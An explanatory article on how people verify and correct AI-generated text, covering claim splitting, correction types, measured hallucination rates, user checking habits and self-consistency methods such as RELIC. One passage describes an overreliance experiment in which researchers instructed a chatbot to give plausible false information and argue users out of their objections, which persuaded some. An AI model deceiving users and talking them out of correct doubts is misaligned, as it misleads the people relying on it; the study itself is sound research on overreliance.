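# How people check and correct AI-generated text

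## What checking AI-generated text involves

Checking AI-generated text means comparing what a language model has written with evidence, and then changing whatever the evidence does not support. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text on request. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. These models produce false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones, so style does little to help readers tell them apart. Whoever wants to use the text, such as a lawyer with a draft brief or a nurse with a summary of a guideline, has to do the checking.

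Even one sentence can hold several things to check. A model's answer described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that researchers use to test language models. The sentence credited the set to Wei and colleagues (2024) and added that it "gathers challenging fact-seeking questions that cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". That makes four claims:

1. Wei and colleagues presented SimpleQA in 2024.
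2. SimpleQA consists of difficult questions of fact.
3. The questions range over many topics.
4. Some of them concern knowledge that goes out of date.

In *HalluHard*, a test of long model answers, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found the reference correct and faulted only the sentence's last claim, because Wei and colleagues wanted questions whose answers should not change over time. A reader who deletes the whole sentence removes three correct claims, while one who checks only that the paper exists leaves the wrong one in.

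A claim is one statement that can be true or false. Researchers who score factual accuracy use nearly the same unit, called an "atomic" claim or fact, which *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes as a statement with a single piece of information. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) split 94 model answers by hand and got 678 claims from 311 sentences, a little over two per sentence. Of these, 661 were factual claims worth checking, 16 were opinions, and one was not a claim.

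How to split a sentence into claims is partly a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and, as such, does not have a king. They note that a checker could treat this as one claim or two, and that if it is split, the second claim makes sense alone only when "it" is replaced with "Canada". The words "as such" arguably add a third claim, that a constitutional monarchy cannot have a king, which is false.

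### Unsupported, false, hallucinated

A false claim conflicts with the facts, while an unsupported claim may still be true, but the checker has not found adequate evidence for it. A claim can therefore go from unsupported to supported when it is checked against different sources. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write an encyclopedia without looking anything up, then checked a sample of the articles claim by claim. One article covers the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society of language-technology researchers. Of ten claims in the article, Wikipedia supported four, contradicted none and left six unresolved. When the same claims were checked against a selected group of other websites, there was support for five of those six.

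"Hallucination" is the usual word for a model's factual errors, but authors define it differently. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on fact-checking, uses it for text that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect. Fan and colleagues count any claim without proper grounding, which can include a true statement with the wrong source attached. The broader sense is more practical for someone checking a text, because a checker who doubts a statement rarely knows at first whether it is false or only unsupported. In this sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact.

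Errors in AI-generated text tend to look ordinary. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts factual hallucinations into three patterns: a fact about one person or place attributed to another, a wrong number or date, and an invented detail that fits the context.

### Checking against a document and against the world

Sometimes the person checking a text already has the evidence. When a manager asks a model to summarise a contract, for example, the manager can check the summary against the contract. When a model answers a general question, the checker has to look for evidence, which could be in any source. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how well an output matches the material or instructions the model received, and "factuality" for how well it matches the real world.

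Whether a text is faithful to its source and whether it is true are separate questions. If a report gives the wrong year for a merger, a summary that repeats the year is faithful to the report but false. A summary that corrects the year without saying so is true, but it no longer reflects what the report said. Whether faithfulness or truth matters more depends on what the reader wants the summary for.

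A reader who has gone through a whole contract without finding a clause knows that the clause is not there, an assurance that a search of the world seldom gives. But this works only if the checker has the whole document. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two systems that answer questions from a collection of research material, using a language model to score each claim against the passages the systems had cited. A length limit at first cut short the passages behind 128 of one system's 132 cited claims and none of the other's 241, so the scoring had to start again on the full passages.

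In that comparison, "contradicted" meant that the passages directly conflicted with the claim, and "unsupported" meant that they did not address it. A claim with no citation automatically received the label "unsupported", whether or not it was true.

### The four corrections

After looking for evidence, the checker can keep the claim, soften it, replace it or delete it. Softening means either coarsening the claim (replacing a detail with a broader one) or hedging it (keeping the detail but marking it as uncertain).

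| Correction | Draft | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The society dates from 1962. | The society dates from 1962. |
| Soften by coarsening | The society dates from 1962. | The society dates from the 1960s. |
| Soften by hedging | The society dates from 1962. | The society probably dates from 1962. |
| Replace | The questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. | The questions have answers that should not change over time. |
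| Delete | Trump was the second black president. | (no sentence) |

An editor can soften a claim by making it less specific or by adding a hedge. Changing a society's founding date from "1962" to "the 1960s" makes the claim more likely to be true, since any year in that decade would fit, but it tells the reader less. "Probably 1962" keeps the exact year and warns the reader that it may be wrong.

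Replacing a claim takes the most work, because the checker must find the right answer as well as doubt the wrong one. Deleting it takes the least, but can remove true statements. Wang and colleagues' annotators deleted 16 sentences, including the one about Trump. Twelve were entirely hallucinated. The annotators deleted the other four because they could not find enough evidence for them, so some of those may have been correct. The editing rules allowed annotators to replace part of a claim, delete part of it or delete all of it. They did not list softening separately, though a replacement can be a vaguer phrase. Which correction is best for the reader depends on how sure the checker is and how valuable the detail is.

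### How a checker errs

A checker can miss an error by letting a wrong claim through, or raise a false alarm by marking a correct claim as wrong. Checkers can easily raise false alarms if they treat a claim as wrong just because they found no evidence for it. For example, a reader who checked the conference article only against Wikipedia and deleted everything it did not cover would have removed five claims that other websites support.

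Software also flags some true claims and accepts some false ones. Fan and colleagues describe how this happens with SAFE, a common automatic checker that looks up each claim with a search engine and reads only the short snippets on the results page. SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported if the supporting passage is deep in a document, in a table or a footnote, and may accept a false claim if an ambiguous snippet seems to support it.

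The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that a checker marks as wrong. Someone who marks six of the ten wrong claims in a text has a detection rate of 60%. Marking every claim would give 100%, so the rate means little without the number of false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because, as Rahman and colleagues warn, it can mislead when one label greatly outnumbers the other. This is often the case with AI text. If 95 of 100 claims are right, a reader who marks nothing is 95% accurate but has caught no errors.

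Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, either because people checked it and missed the errors or because they never checked it.

Even careful checkers sometimes disagree. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to judge more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The work took around ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. The students agreed on 92.5% of their verdicts about whether the source supported the claim.

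### How often current systems get facts wrong

AI text has no general error rate. The rates measured in 2026 vary enormously, mostly because the measurements used different questions and scorers counted different things as errors.

HalluHard tests language models with questions that call for detailed answers on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns. A second language model writes the follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three fields, Fan and colleagues took up to five claims from each answer. An automatic judge then fetched the sources, in full text where it could, and failed a claim if the reference was wrong or the source did not support it. In programming, the judge scored whole answers and failed any that installed, imported or called something that does not exist.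 The table gives the percentage that failed for two strong models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
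| GPT-5.2-thinking, no web search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |

The averages combine figures for individual claims with figures for whole answers. Without the programming column, the mean for GPT-5.2 with web search rises to about 46%, while the mean for Opus 4.5 stays near 31%. Web search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 with law.

These figures are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose fields where obscure detail matters and took half of their research questions from papers with 5 to 30 citations. They report that the rate for GPT-5 family models can fall to about 1%, even without web access, on LongFact, an older test with well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8% without web access. The judge also makes mistakes. In the sample that the two students checked, it disagreed with the human consensus on roughly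 one in eight verdicts about whether a source supported a claim.

The results for Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia are very different. A language model compared each claim in a random sample of articles by GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with Wikipedia. It found 68.4% of the claims supported and 1.2% refuted, and could not settle 30.5%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main failure in such text is "silence, not error". That reading is generous, because they concede in their abstract that the evidence cannot separate obscure knowledge from plausible invention. If the labels are right, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 1.2% to nearly 32%.

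*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether more recent models can back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. By the strict standard, the quotes supported 76.9% of the claims from GPT-5.4, 73.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and only 37.8% of those from Claude Opus 5. These figures measure support rather than truth, since a correct claim can have a badly chosen quote. Length strongly affected the result for Opus 5, whose quotes supported 59.3% of its claims of under 25 words and 28.1% of those of 35 words or more. A long claim has more parts for a quote to cover, the same problem as with SimpleQA. Opus 5 also wrote far more long claims than Gemini did, though it trailed Gemini on the short ones too.

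*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about supplied documents. It asked about people or things that do not exist and counted how often the models made up an answer. With about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context, the best of 35 models did so 1.19% of the time at its most favourable settings, and 17 of the 35 did so more than a quarter of the time. With 200,000 tokens, every model did so at least 10% of the time.

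The newest systems are probably better, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checked whether the new answer contained any error, and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that it chose these conversations because they tend to produce hallucinations, and that error rates should be much higher on them than in ordinary use.

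## Deciding what to check and where to look

Few people have time to check every claim in a text, so most check a few and trust the rest. The two students who checked a sample of HalluHard's answers needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking a page with forty claims would take more than three hours.

### How often people check

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked the chatbot's output some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Most often, they looked for more information online, reviewed the sources the chatbot gave, or read what other internet users had said.

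Checking appears much rarer in other surveys. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two, both involving accounting firms. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked. These results need not conflict with the earlier ones, because someone who checks a legal answer but not a recipe can truthfully say both that they check and that they rely on unchecked output.

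People also mean different things by checking. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), 93% to 100% of students who used a language model for an assignment reported verifying its output in at least one way. But "manual reasoning" was one of the options, so a student who read an answer and found it sensible could count as having verified it.

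Browsing records suggest that few people open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a source link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. Some may have used the ordinary results to check the summary, and many everyday searches need no checking. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits, but the comparison is rough because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches.

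Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and recorded how often the students clicked a reference or held the mouse over it. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample was tiny, and mouse records don't show whether students skipped the references because they already knew the answer to a question, such as why leaves change colour.

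Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers far more people but records less of what they do. Anthropic used software to look for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced a document, an app or some other finished product, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. It also notes that people may have tested the product or shown it to a colleague outside the conversation.

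General surveys probably overstate how much people check, and click records understate it. People seem to report more reliably when asked specific questions. In an experiment for *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants stated for each question whether they had relied on the AI, its links or their own search, and the logs showed the same pattern.

### Sixteen researchers at work

*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people choose what to check. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched 16 academic researchers (11 doctoral students and five postdocs) over Zoom. Each participant spent half an hour thinking aloud while doing a research task they had already planned to do with a language model, then completed a questionnaire and a 15-minute interview. The team did not tell participants until the interview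 that the study was about checking, to avoid prompting them to check.

These were real tasks, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, and the participants would bear the consequences of any errors. But thinking aloud captures only the decisions that people put into words, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see most of the quick decisions not to check. Their study is therefore good evidence of why people check, but not of how often they do. Most participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the particular errors they met may also be dated.

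Visani Scozzi and colleagues identified seven factors that influenced the decision:

1. the type of task
2. how important checking seemed
3. the cost of checking compared with its benefit
4. how accurate the answer seemed
5. how far the participant trusted the model
6. how relevant the answer seemed
7. whether the conversation was consistent

How people checked the output depended a good deal on the task. Researchers looking for literature opened links and searched for the papers, mostly because they distrusted the model's references. Of the three who wanted ideas for a research proposal, two did not check where the ideas came from. One said, "It's the idea that counts." People summarising a paper they knew checked selectively, while those with an unfamiliar paper often accepted the summary as it stood.

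Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. This saves effort if they never use most of what they read. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. They also cite earlier research in which information people had taken as true kept influencing their reasoning.

Small oddities in an answer often prompted a check. One participant went back to a paper because the summary did not sound like its authors, and another because the model had merged two items in a list. Two people also checked bold statements that had no reference. A neat list of references reassured one participant, who said "I like the look of that", but reminded another of the "phantom references" that ChatGPT had produced before.

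Other features of the answers made participants slower to become suspicious. The models often began by paraphrasing the prompt, which made the whole answer seem relevant. One participant found a cited paper whose title fitted the question well, and learned only by opening it that it was about something else. Another had asked for papers on storytelling and was confused when a later answer left the subject out. After rereading the conversation, they realised that the first answer had mentioned storytelling but suggested no papers on it.

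### How prior knowledge can mislead

All 16 participants used what they already knew to judge whether an answer was accurate. Errors in AI text tend to look ordinary, so readers can often spot one only when it conflicts with something they know. Two participants decided to check because the model seemed to have attributed a claim to the wrong source, which a newcomer to the subject would probably have missed.

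People can also rely on what they already know instead of checking. A participant exploring ideas about race and feminist movements recognised the term "intersectionality" in an answer and decided to build on it, leaving the library search for later. But recognising a term shows only that the concept exists, and the model's description of it could still be wrong.

Being unfamiliar with a subject doesn't reliably make people careful either. One participant, new to a method of evaluation, turned from the model's explanation to its sources because "I don't know what I'm doing". Later in the session, the same person came across another unfamiliar term and accepted it: "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". A different participant admitted accepting answers on unfamiliar subjects if they sounded plausible.

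### Weighing effort against harm

Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe their participants as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. Stated as a rule, this means checking a claim when the expected harm of an error exceeds the effort of checking. The expected harm is the chance that the claim is wrong multiplied by the damage the error would do.

Suppose a wrong date in a report would take its author an hour to correct, while looking up the date takes three minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5%, because 5% of an hour is three minutes. An author who guesses that the chance is 2% will skip the check. If the true chance is 30%, roughly the share of claims that failed for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search on HalluHard's difficult questions, skipping the check is a mistake because the expected correction time is 18 minutes. The 5% threshold assumes that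 looking up the date always exposes an error. If it does so only half the time, the threshold doubles to 10%.

The participants seemed fairly good at judging harm. Six of them noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. One saw that the model had written "GPT-4" where the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can also process images, and said that "it kind of doesn't matter because it amounts to the same thing". The same person wanted to find out where the paper's data came from, because the task was to understand the dataset. The rule works here as long as nobody later uses the summary to find out which model the paper tested.

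The likelihood of an error is much harder to judge. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT before, checked a quotation against the paper and found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The model had apparently joined them. The participant concluded "So it's correct" and didn't check the next two quotations. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence about the others. If 30% of a model's quotations were wrong, a single check would still find no error 70% of the time.

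Some people also confuse the chance of an error with the harm it would do. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of hallucinations. One respondent trusted ChatGPT's information "100%" when it was "ok to be wrong", but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. The stakes affect how much harm an error does, but not how accurate the model is. This confusion is fairly harmless when it leads people to check important claims, but does more damage if they come to believe the unimportant ones and repeat them elsewhere.

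Users who do not notice errors have little reason to revise their estimates. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 19% of people said that a chatbot had never given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days, but people can report only the errors they recognise. More than 95% felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

So the rule is least useful to someone new to a subject, who has little to base an estimate on. Such a reader can do better by checking the claims that could do the most harm if wrong, however plausible they sound. Another respondent in Ryser and colleagues' study similarly relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions but would not trust it on important and complex ones, especially outside their own knowledge.

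There is little evidence that people actually check more when the stakes are higher, though some say they do. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for checking. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and found none that compared different subjects. Warren and colleagues have since done so, showing each of 5,151 people an answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever sign of confidence or sources came with them, but the experiment measured their opinions of the answers, not whether they would check them.

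When checking takes too much work, people can also stop using the model for that task. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of long-term users, describes 22 people who stopped using it for some tasks but kept using it for others.

### Where people look

When the 16 researchers decided to check something, they often did so outside the chatbot, using a search engine, a digital library or the original paper. They usually combined several methods, all of which could fail.

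| What the researchers did | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Asked the model for sources | One participant asked three times and got invented references, along with the same two links |
| Looked up a cited source | Some links led to missing or different pages, and one reference did not appear in Google Scholar at all |
| Judged the standing of a source | One answer left out the publisher, so the participant had to look elsewhere |
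| Searched a paper for the model's words | The model had rephrased the passage, or the participant could not remember its exact wording |
| Asked a more focused question | One participant was no wiser afterwards and turned to a familiar paper |
| Compared the answer with the prompt | The opening matched the prompt, so the mismatch emerged only after more reading |

A checker who can't find a reference has still learned not to rely on it, but anyone who wants to keep the claim has to find another source.

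A failed search for words in a paper is easy to misread. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from ChatGPT's answer, and found nothing, but then found the passage by searching for "mind perception". Someone who gave up after the first search could easily have wrongly concluded that the paper didn't support the answer.

Checking a second source helps only if that source is more reliable on the point in question. In one case, the check introduced an error. A participant was using a version of ChatGPT connected to Consensus, a search tool for research papers. The chatbot called one paper a "study", but the Consensus page wrongly labelled it a systematic review, a structured survey of earlier research. The participant believed the page because they distrusted the chatbot, and discarded the paper because they did not want systematic reviews.

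Some participants compared answers from several models, and one was pleased that Gemini and ChatGPT had "some common answer". Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but models are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistake. The participant who distrusted ChatGPT's arithmetic and ran the numbers in a programming tool had a much better check, because the tool calculates the answer independently.

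### Asking the model about its own claim

The easiest place to ask about a claim is the conversation that produced it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model keeps defending an error. They logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a GPT-4-based chatbot, which they had instructed to give plausible false information and to justify it if anyone objected.

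The participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. Liu and colleagues had prepared a wrong ranking for the chatbot to give, along with 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the trip. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's scores with and without the chatbot.

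Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, to show which went with high or low overreliance. On the Copenhagen task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summary task, careful reading at the start and precise editing later both went with low overreliance. In the ranking task, the more independent participants read the chatbot's answer and then completed the list themselves, while others went back to the chatbot for one item after another.

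These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues concede that the time limit may have encouraged some of the hasty behaviour. People who paste quickly may be overrelying on the model or just trying to finish.

Nine people in the ranking task instead paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote questions to the chatbot. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" They doubted the answer but tended to adopt it anyway. One participant with high overreliance said, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

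The experiment made this outcome likely because the chatbot was instructed not to back down. Outside the laboratory, a model may correct itself when a user objects, but it may also abandon a correct answer. In both cases, the user has consulted only the model that made the claim.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between scepticism, attempted checking, successful checking and reliance, which helps explain what went wrong here. The nine participants were sceptical and tried to check the answer, but the check failed and they relied on the answer anyway. A study that recorded only the final rankings would not have distinguished them from people who never doubted the answer. Most of the research has this limitation. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. Telling the nine participants to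 be more sceptical would probably have helped little, because they already had doubts and needed somewhere else to look.

Finding an independent source is harder when the chatbot belongs to the organisation whose rules the user wants to know. Blanchard and colleagues found little direct evidence of how people check such chatbots, but they describe the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer who has just asked the airline's chatbot has no obvious reason to check the answer against another page of the same site.

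## Judging whether a claim is supported

A checker who has found evidence about a claim must still decide whether it is good enough. Often the evidence is mixed, as when one source agrees, another gives a different date and a third does not mention the matter. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) records the rules people use in this situation. It introduces a tool, also called RELIC, that compares a model's answer with other answers the same model gives to the same prompt. The answers vary because a language model picks each word partly at random. Researchers call the degree of agreement between them self-consistency, and often take it as a sign of the model's confidence.

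RELIC counts a claim as "supported" if another of the model's answers makes the same claim. This is much weaker than support from a good source, but people could apply the same rules to three websites that partly agree.

### Comparing answers by hand

Before building the tool, Cheng and colleagues watched five people do the job without it: a journalist, two doctoral students in business and two language-technology researchers. Each used OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, to answer questions on three topics, such as a famous person's life or an organisation's history. The participants knew the model could be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues encouraged them to generate several answers and compare them.

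Four of the five looked at the probability that the model had given each word, but found it a poor guide. A low probability may reflect only a choice of wording, such as "footballer" instead of "football player".

Participants found it hard to compare whole answers, and none generated more than five per question. One said they would trust the model if the first three answers agreed, and that even with ten they would pick three at random to read. Another complained of having to go back and forth and "memorize everything".

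### How RELIC counts support

RELIC takes over the comparison in six steps:

1. It sends the user's prompt to the model many times. One answer becomes the text to check, and the others (20 in the example that Cheng and colleagues describe) serve as samples.
2. A language model splits each sentence of the text into claims. A sentence about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández yields five, including that he is Spanish and that he plays for Manchester City.
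3. The language model turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
4. A question-answering program looks for the answer in every sample.
5. Another program groups answers with the same meaning, such as "Spanish" and "from Spain", and compares each group with the claim. "Portuguese" contradicts the claim that he is Spanish. "European" is neutral, because it neither confirms the claim nor rules it out.
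6. RELIC shows how many samples support the claim, contradict it or are neutral. Small bars above the keywords in the text give the proportions, with a gap for samples in which the program found no answer.

The program can overlook an answer, especially one that the sample only implies, so a gap does not always mean the sample left the subject out. Users can check by clicking through to the sentences behind each count.

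### The rules people used

Ten people aged 25 to 54 then used the tool to check and edit a biography written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The biography was of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo lawn ornament. They thought aloud as they worked, then filled in a survey and gave an interview. All ten said the number of supporting samples mattered most. They disagreed about claims that most samples left out and none contradicted.

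Across the two studies, participants described or used six rules:

- Keep a claim if more samples support it than contradict it (two of the first five people).
- Reject any claim that a sample contradicts, but tolerate samples that leave it out (one of the first five).
- Reject a claim that most samples leave out (one of the first five and two of the ten).
- Demand strong support for the main facts, but accept a detail if nothing contradicts it (one of the ten).
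- Distrust the whole text if the samples waver on a key fact, such as the person's profession (one of the first five).
- Accept a claim if it fits the rest of the text (five of the ten).

People mixed these rules. One participant, whom Cheng and colleagues call David, kept 1936 as Featherstone's birth year because over half the samples gave it, although others ranged from 1920 to 1933. He removed "in 1956" from another sentence for lack of support, but kept the claim that Featherstone had succeeded "after much trial and error" because "[it] makes sense", even though no sample supported it.

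An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a model has written a biography of a little-known woman, and RELIC has compared three of the biography's claims with 20 samples.

| Claim | Support | Neutral | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was an architect | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| She came from Porto | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| She kept bees | 1 | 19 | 0 |

Profession and birthplace are main facts here, and beekeeping is a detail. The participants gave no exact thresholds, so "strong support" will mean at least 15 samples. The rest of the biography describes buildings she designed in Porto.

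| Rule | Architect | Porto | Bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support than contradiction | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| No contradiction | Reject | Keep | Keep |
| Not missing from most samples | Keep | Reject | Reject |
| Strong support for main facts, no contradiction for details | Reject | Reject | Keep |
| No trust in the text if a key fact wavers | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Fits the context | Keep | Keep | No verdict |

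Each rule gives a different set of verdicts. There is a case for the strictest one, even though it looks excessive for the beekeeping claim, which nothing contradicts. If six samples give her another profession, the model may have confused her with someone else, and that person may be the beekeeper.

### How well agreement tracks truth

Cheng and colleagues' study of ten people cannot show which rule works best, because it reported what participants did and how they rated the tool, but not how many of their verdicts were right. Participants rated the tool an average of 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but only 4.6 for their confidence when using it.

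Cheng and colleagues tested the counts separately on 181 biographies by InstructGPT and 157 by ChatGPT. Human annotators had already marked the claims in them as supported or unsupported, which the researchers treated as true or false. They generated 20 more samples for each biography and measured the share that supported each claim.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for true claims | 56% | 63% |
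| Average support for false claims | 16% | 28% |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.764 |

AUROC, a standard score for this kind of test, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has more support than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

These averages also show roughly how much a reader learns from one extra sample. About 66% of ChatGPT's claims were true, excluding those the annotators marked as irrelevant. The chance that a claim is true rises to about 81% if one extra sample supports it and falls to about 50% if the sample does not. A reader who deleted every claim that the extra sample did not support would therefore delete about as many true claims as false ones.

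Each additional sample from a model adds less evidence than an independent one would, because the samples share the model's gaps and mistaken associations. For InstructGPT, a sample was 3.6 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. If samples were independent, three supporting ones would multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 47 and turn an even chance into 98%, but the actual increase is smaller.

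The benefit of extra samples levels off quickly. With InstructGPT, three samples gave an AUROC above 0.80, and 20 raised it only to 0.856. The participants who read three to five answers by hand would therefore have gained little from reading more.

Cheng and colleagues also examined the claims labelled false that had the most support, taking the top tenth for each model. Annotators had mislabelled true claims as false in 80 of the 171 cases for InstructGPT and 92 of the 129 for ChatGPT. Strong agreement was therefore more reliable than it had appeared from the original labels.

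Of the remaining 91 InstructGPT errors, 40 came from biographies in which the model described the wrong person, often with the wrong profession. This supports the idea that a mistake about a key fact should cast doubt on the whole text. But these errors were among the most consistent across samples, so a reader who relies on disagreement between samples would probably miss many of them. Other errors involved wrong numbers, outdated facts or a better-known place substituted for the right one. For example, InstructGPT wrote that a man from Ripley, Tennessee, came from Nashville, the state capital.

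### When the samples leave a claim out

A sample may omit a claim because the model is unsure of it or because the detail is minor. Short answers to the same question often differ in which minor details they include. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son et al., 2024) compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers and found that some pairs gave the same main answer with different supporting details, or with more details in one than in the other.

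Whether to tolerate such gaps is the main point on which the RELIC participants differed, and later work has tested software versions of their rules. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, write biographies and short texts about science and geography. They compared each claim with ten further samples and scored it in three ways:

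- by how strongly the samples supported it
- by how free they were of contradiction, which tolerates gaps
- by support relative to contradiction, leaving neutral samples aside

Counting the samples that support a claim worked best for every model on both kinds of text. The invented biography shows why. No sample contradicts the claim about bees, so a score based only on contradictions rates it the same as a claim that all 20 samples repeat. A score that weighs support against contradiction even ranks the bee claim, which one sample supports and none contradict, above the architect claim, which 13 support and six contradict.

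So an omission casts some doubt on a claim, but it is a poor reason to delete it. When Bouchard and colleagues kept only the better-supported half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this kept about 45 true and 5 false ones and discarded about 27 true and 23 false ones, so more than half of the discarded claims were true. A reader with time to look things up would do better to check the weakly supported claims than to delete them.

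These figures may understate accuracy, because a language model graded the claims against Wikipedia alone.

### When the samples repeat an error

Self-consistency is still somewhat informative for newer models. Bouchard and colleagues' best scores for each model ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies and from 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography. But a model can also repeat the same error every time, and such errors seem to make up a growing share of those that remain as models improve.

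In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats in all 15 further samples. They tested Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but as many or slightly more self-consistent errors than smaller models did.

A standard method based on agreement separated correct answers from errors that varied between samples well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse. These low scores partly follow from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, while a model's correct answers sometimes vary. Still, resampling will not expose these errors, however many times the reader repeats it.

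*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports the same pattern in stronger models on the American law school admission test. It compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others, using five answers from each model to each question. When these models got a question wrong, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. Taking the majority answer instead of the first one corrected GPT-5's answer on only 18 of 1,037 questions.

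Comparing samples also works better on some subjects than on others. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested whether models' answers changed when the form of multiple-choice prompts changed, for instance when the options were reordered. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, the models mostly repeated the same errors. On medical questions, more than half the answers changed with the prompt. Comparing samples is therefore more useful when a model is guessing at an obscure fact than when it has learned a common myth.

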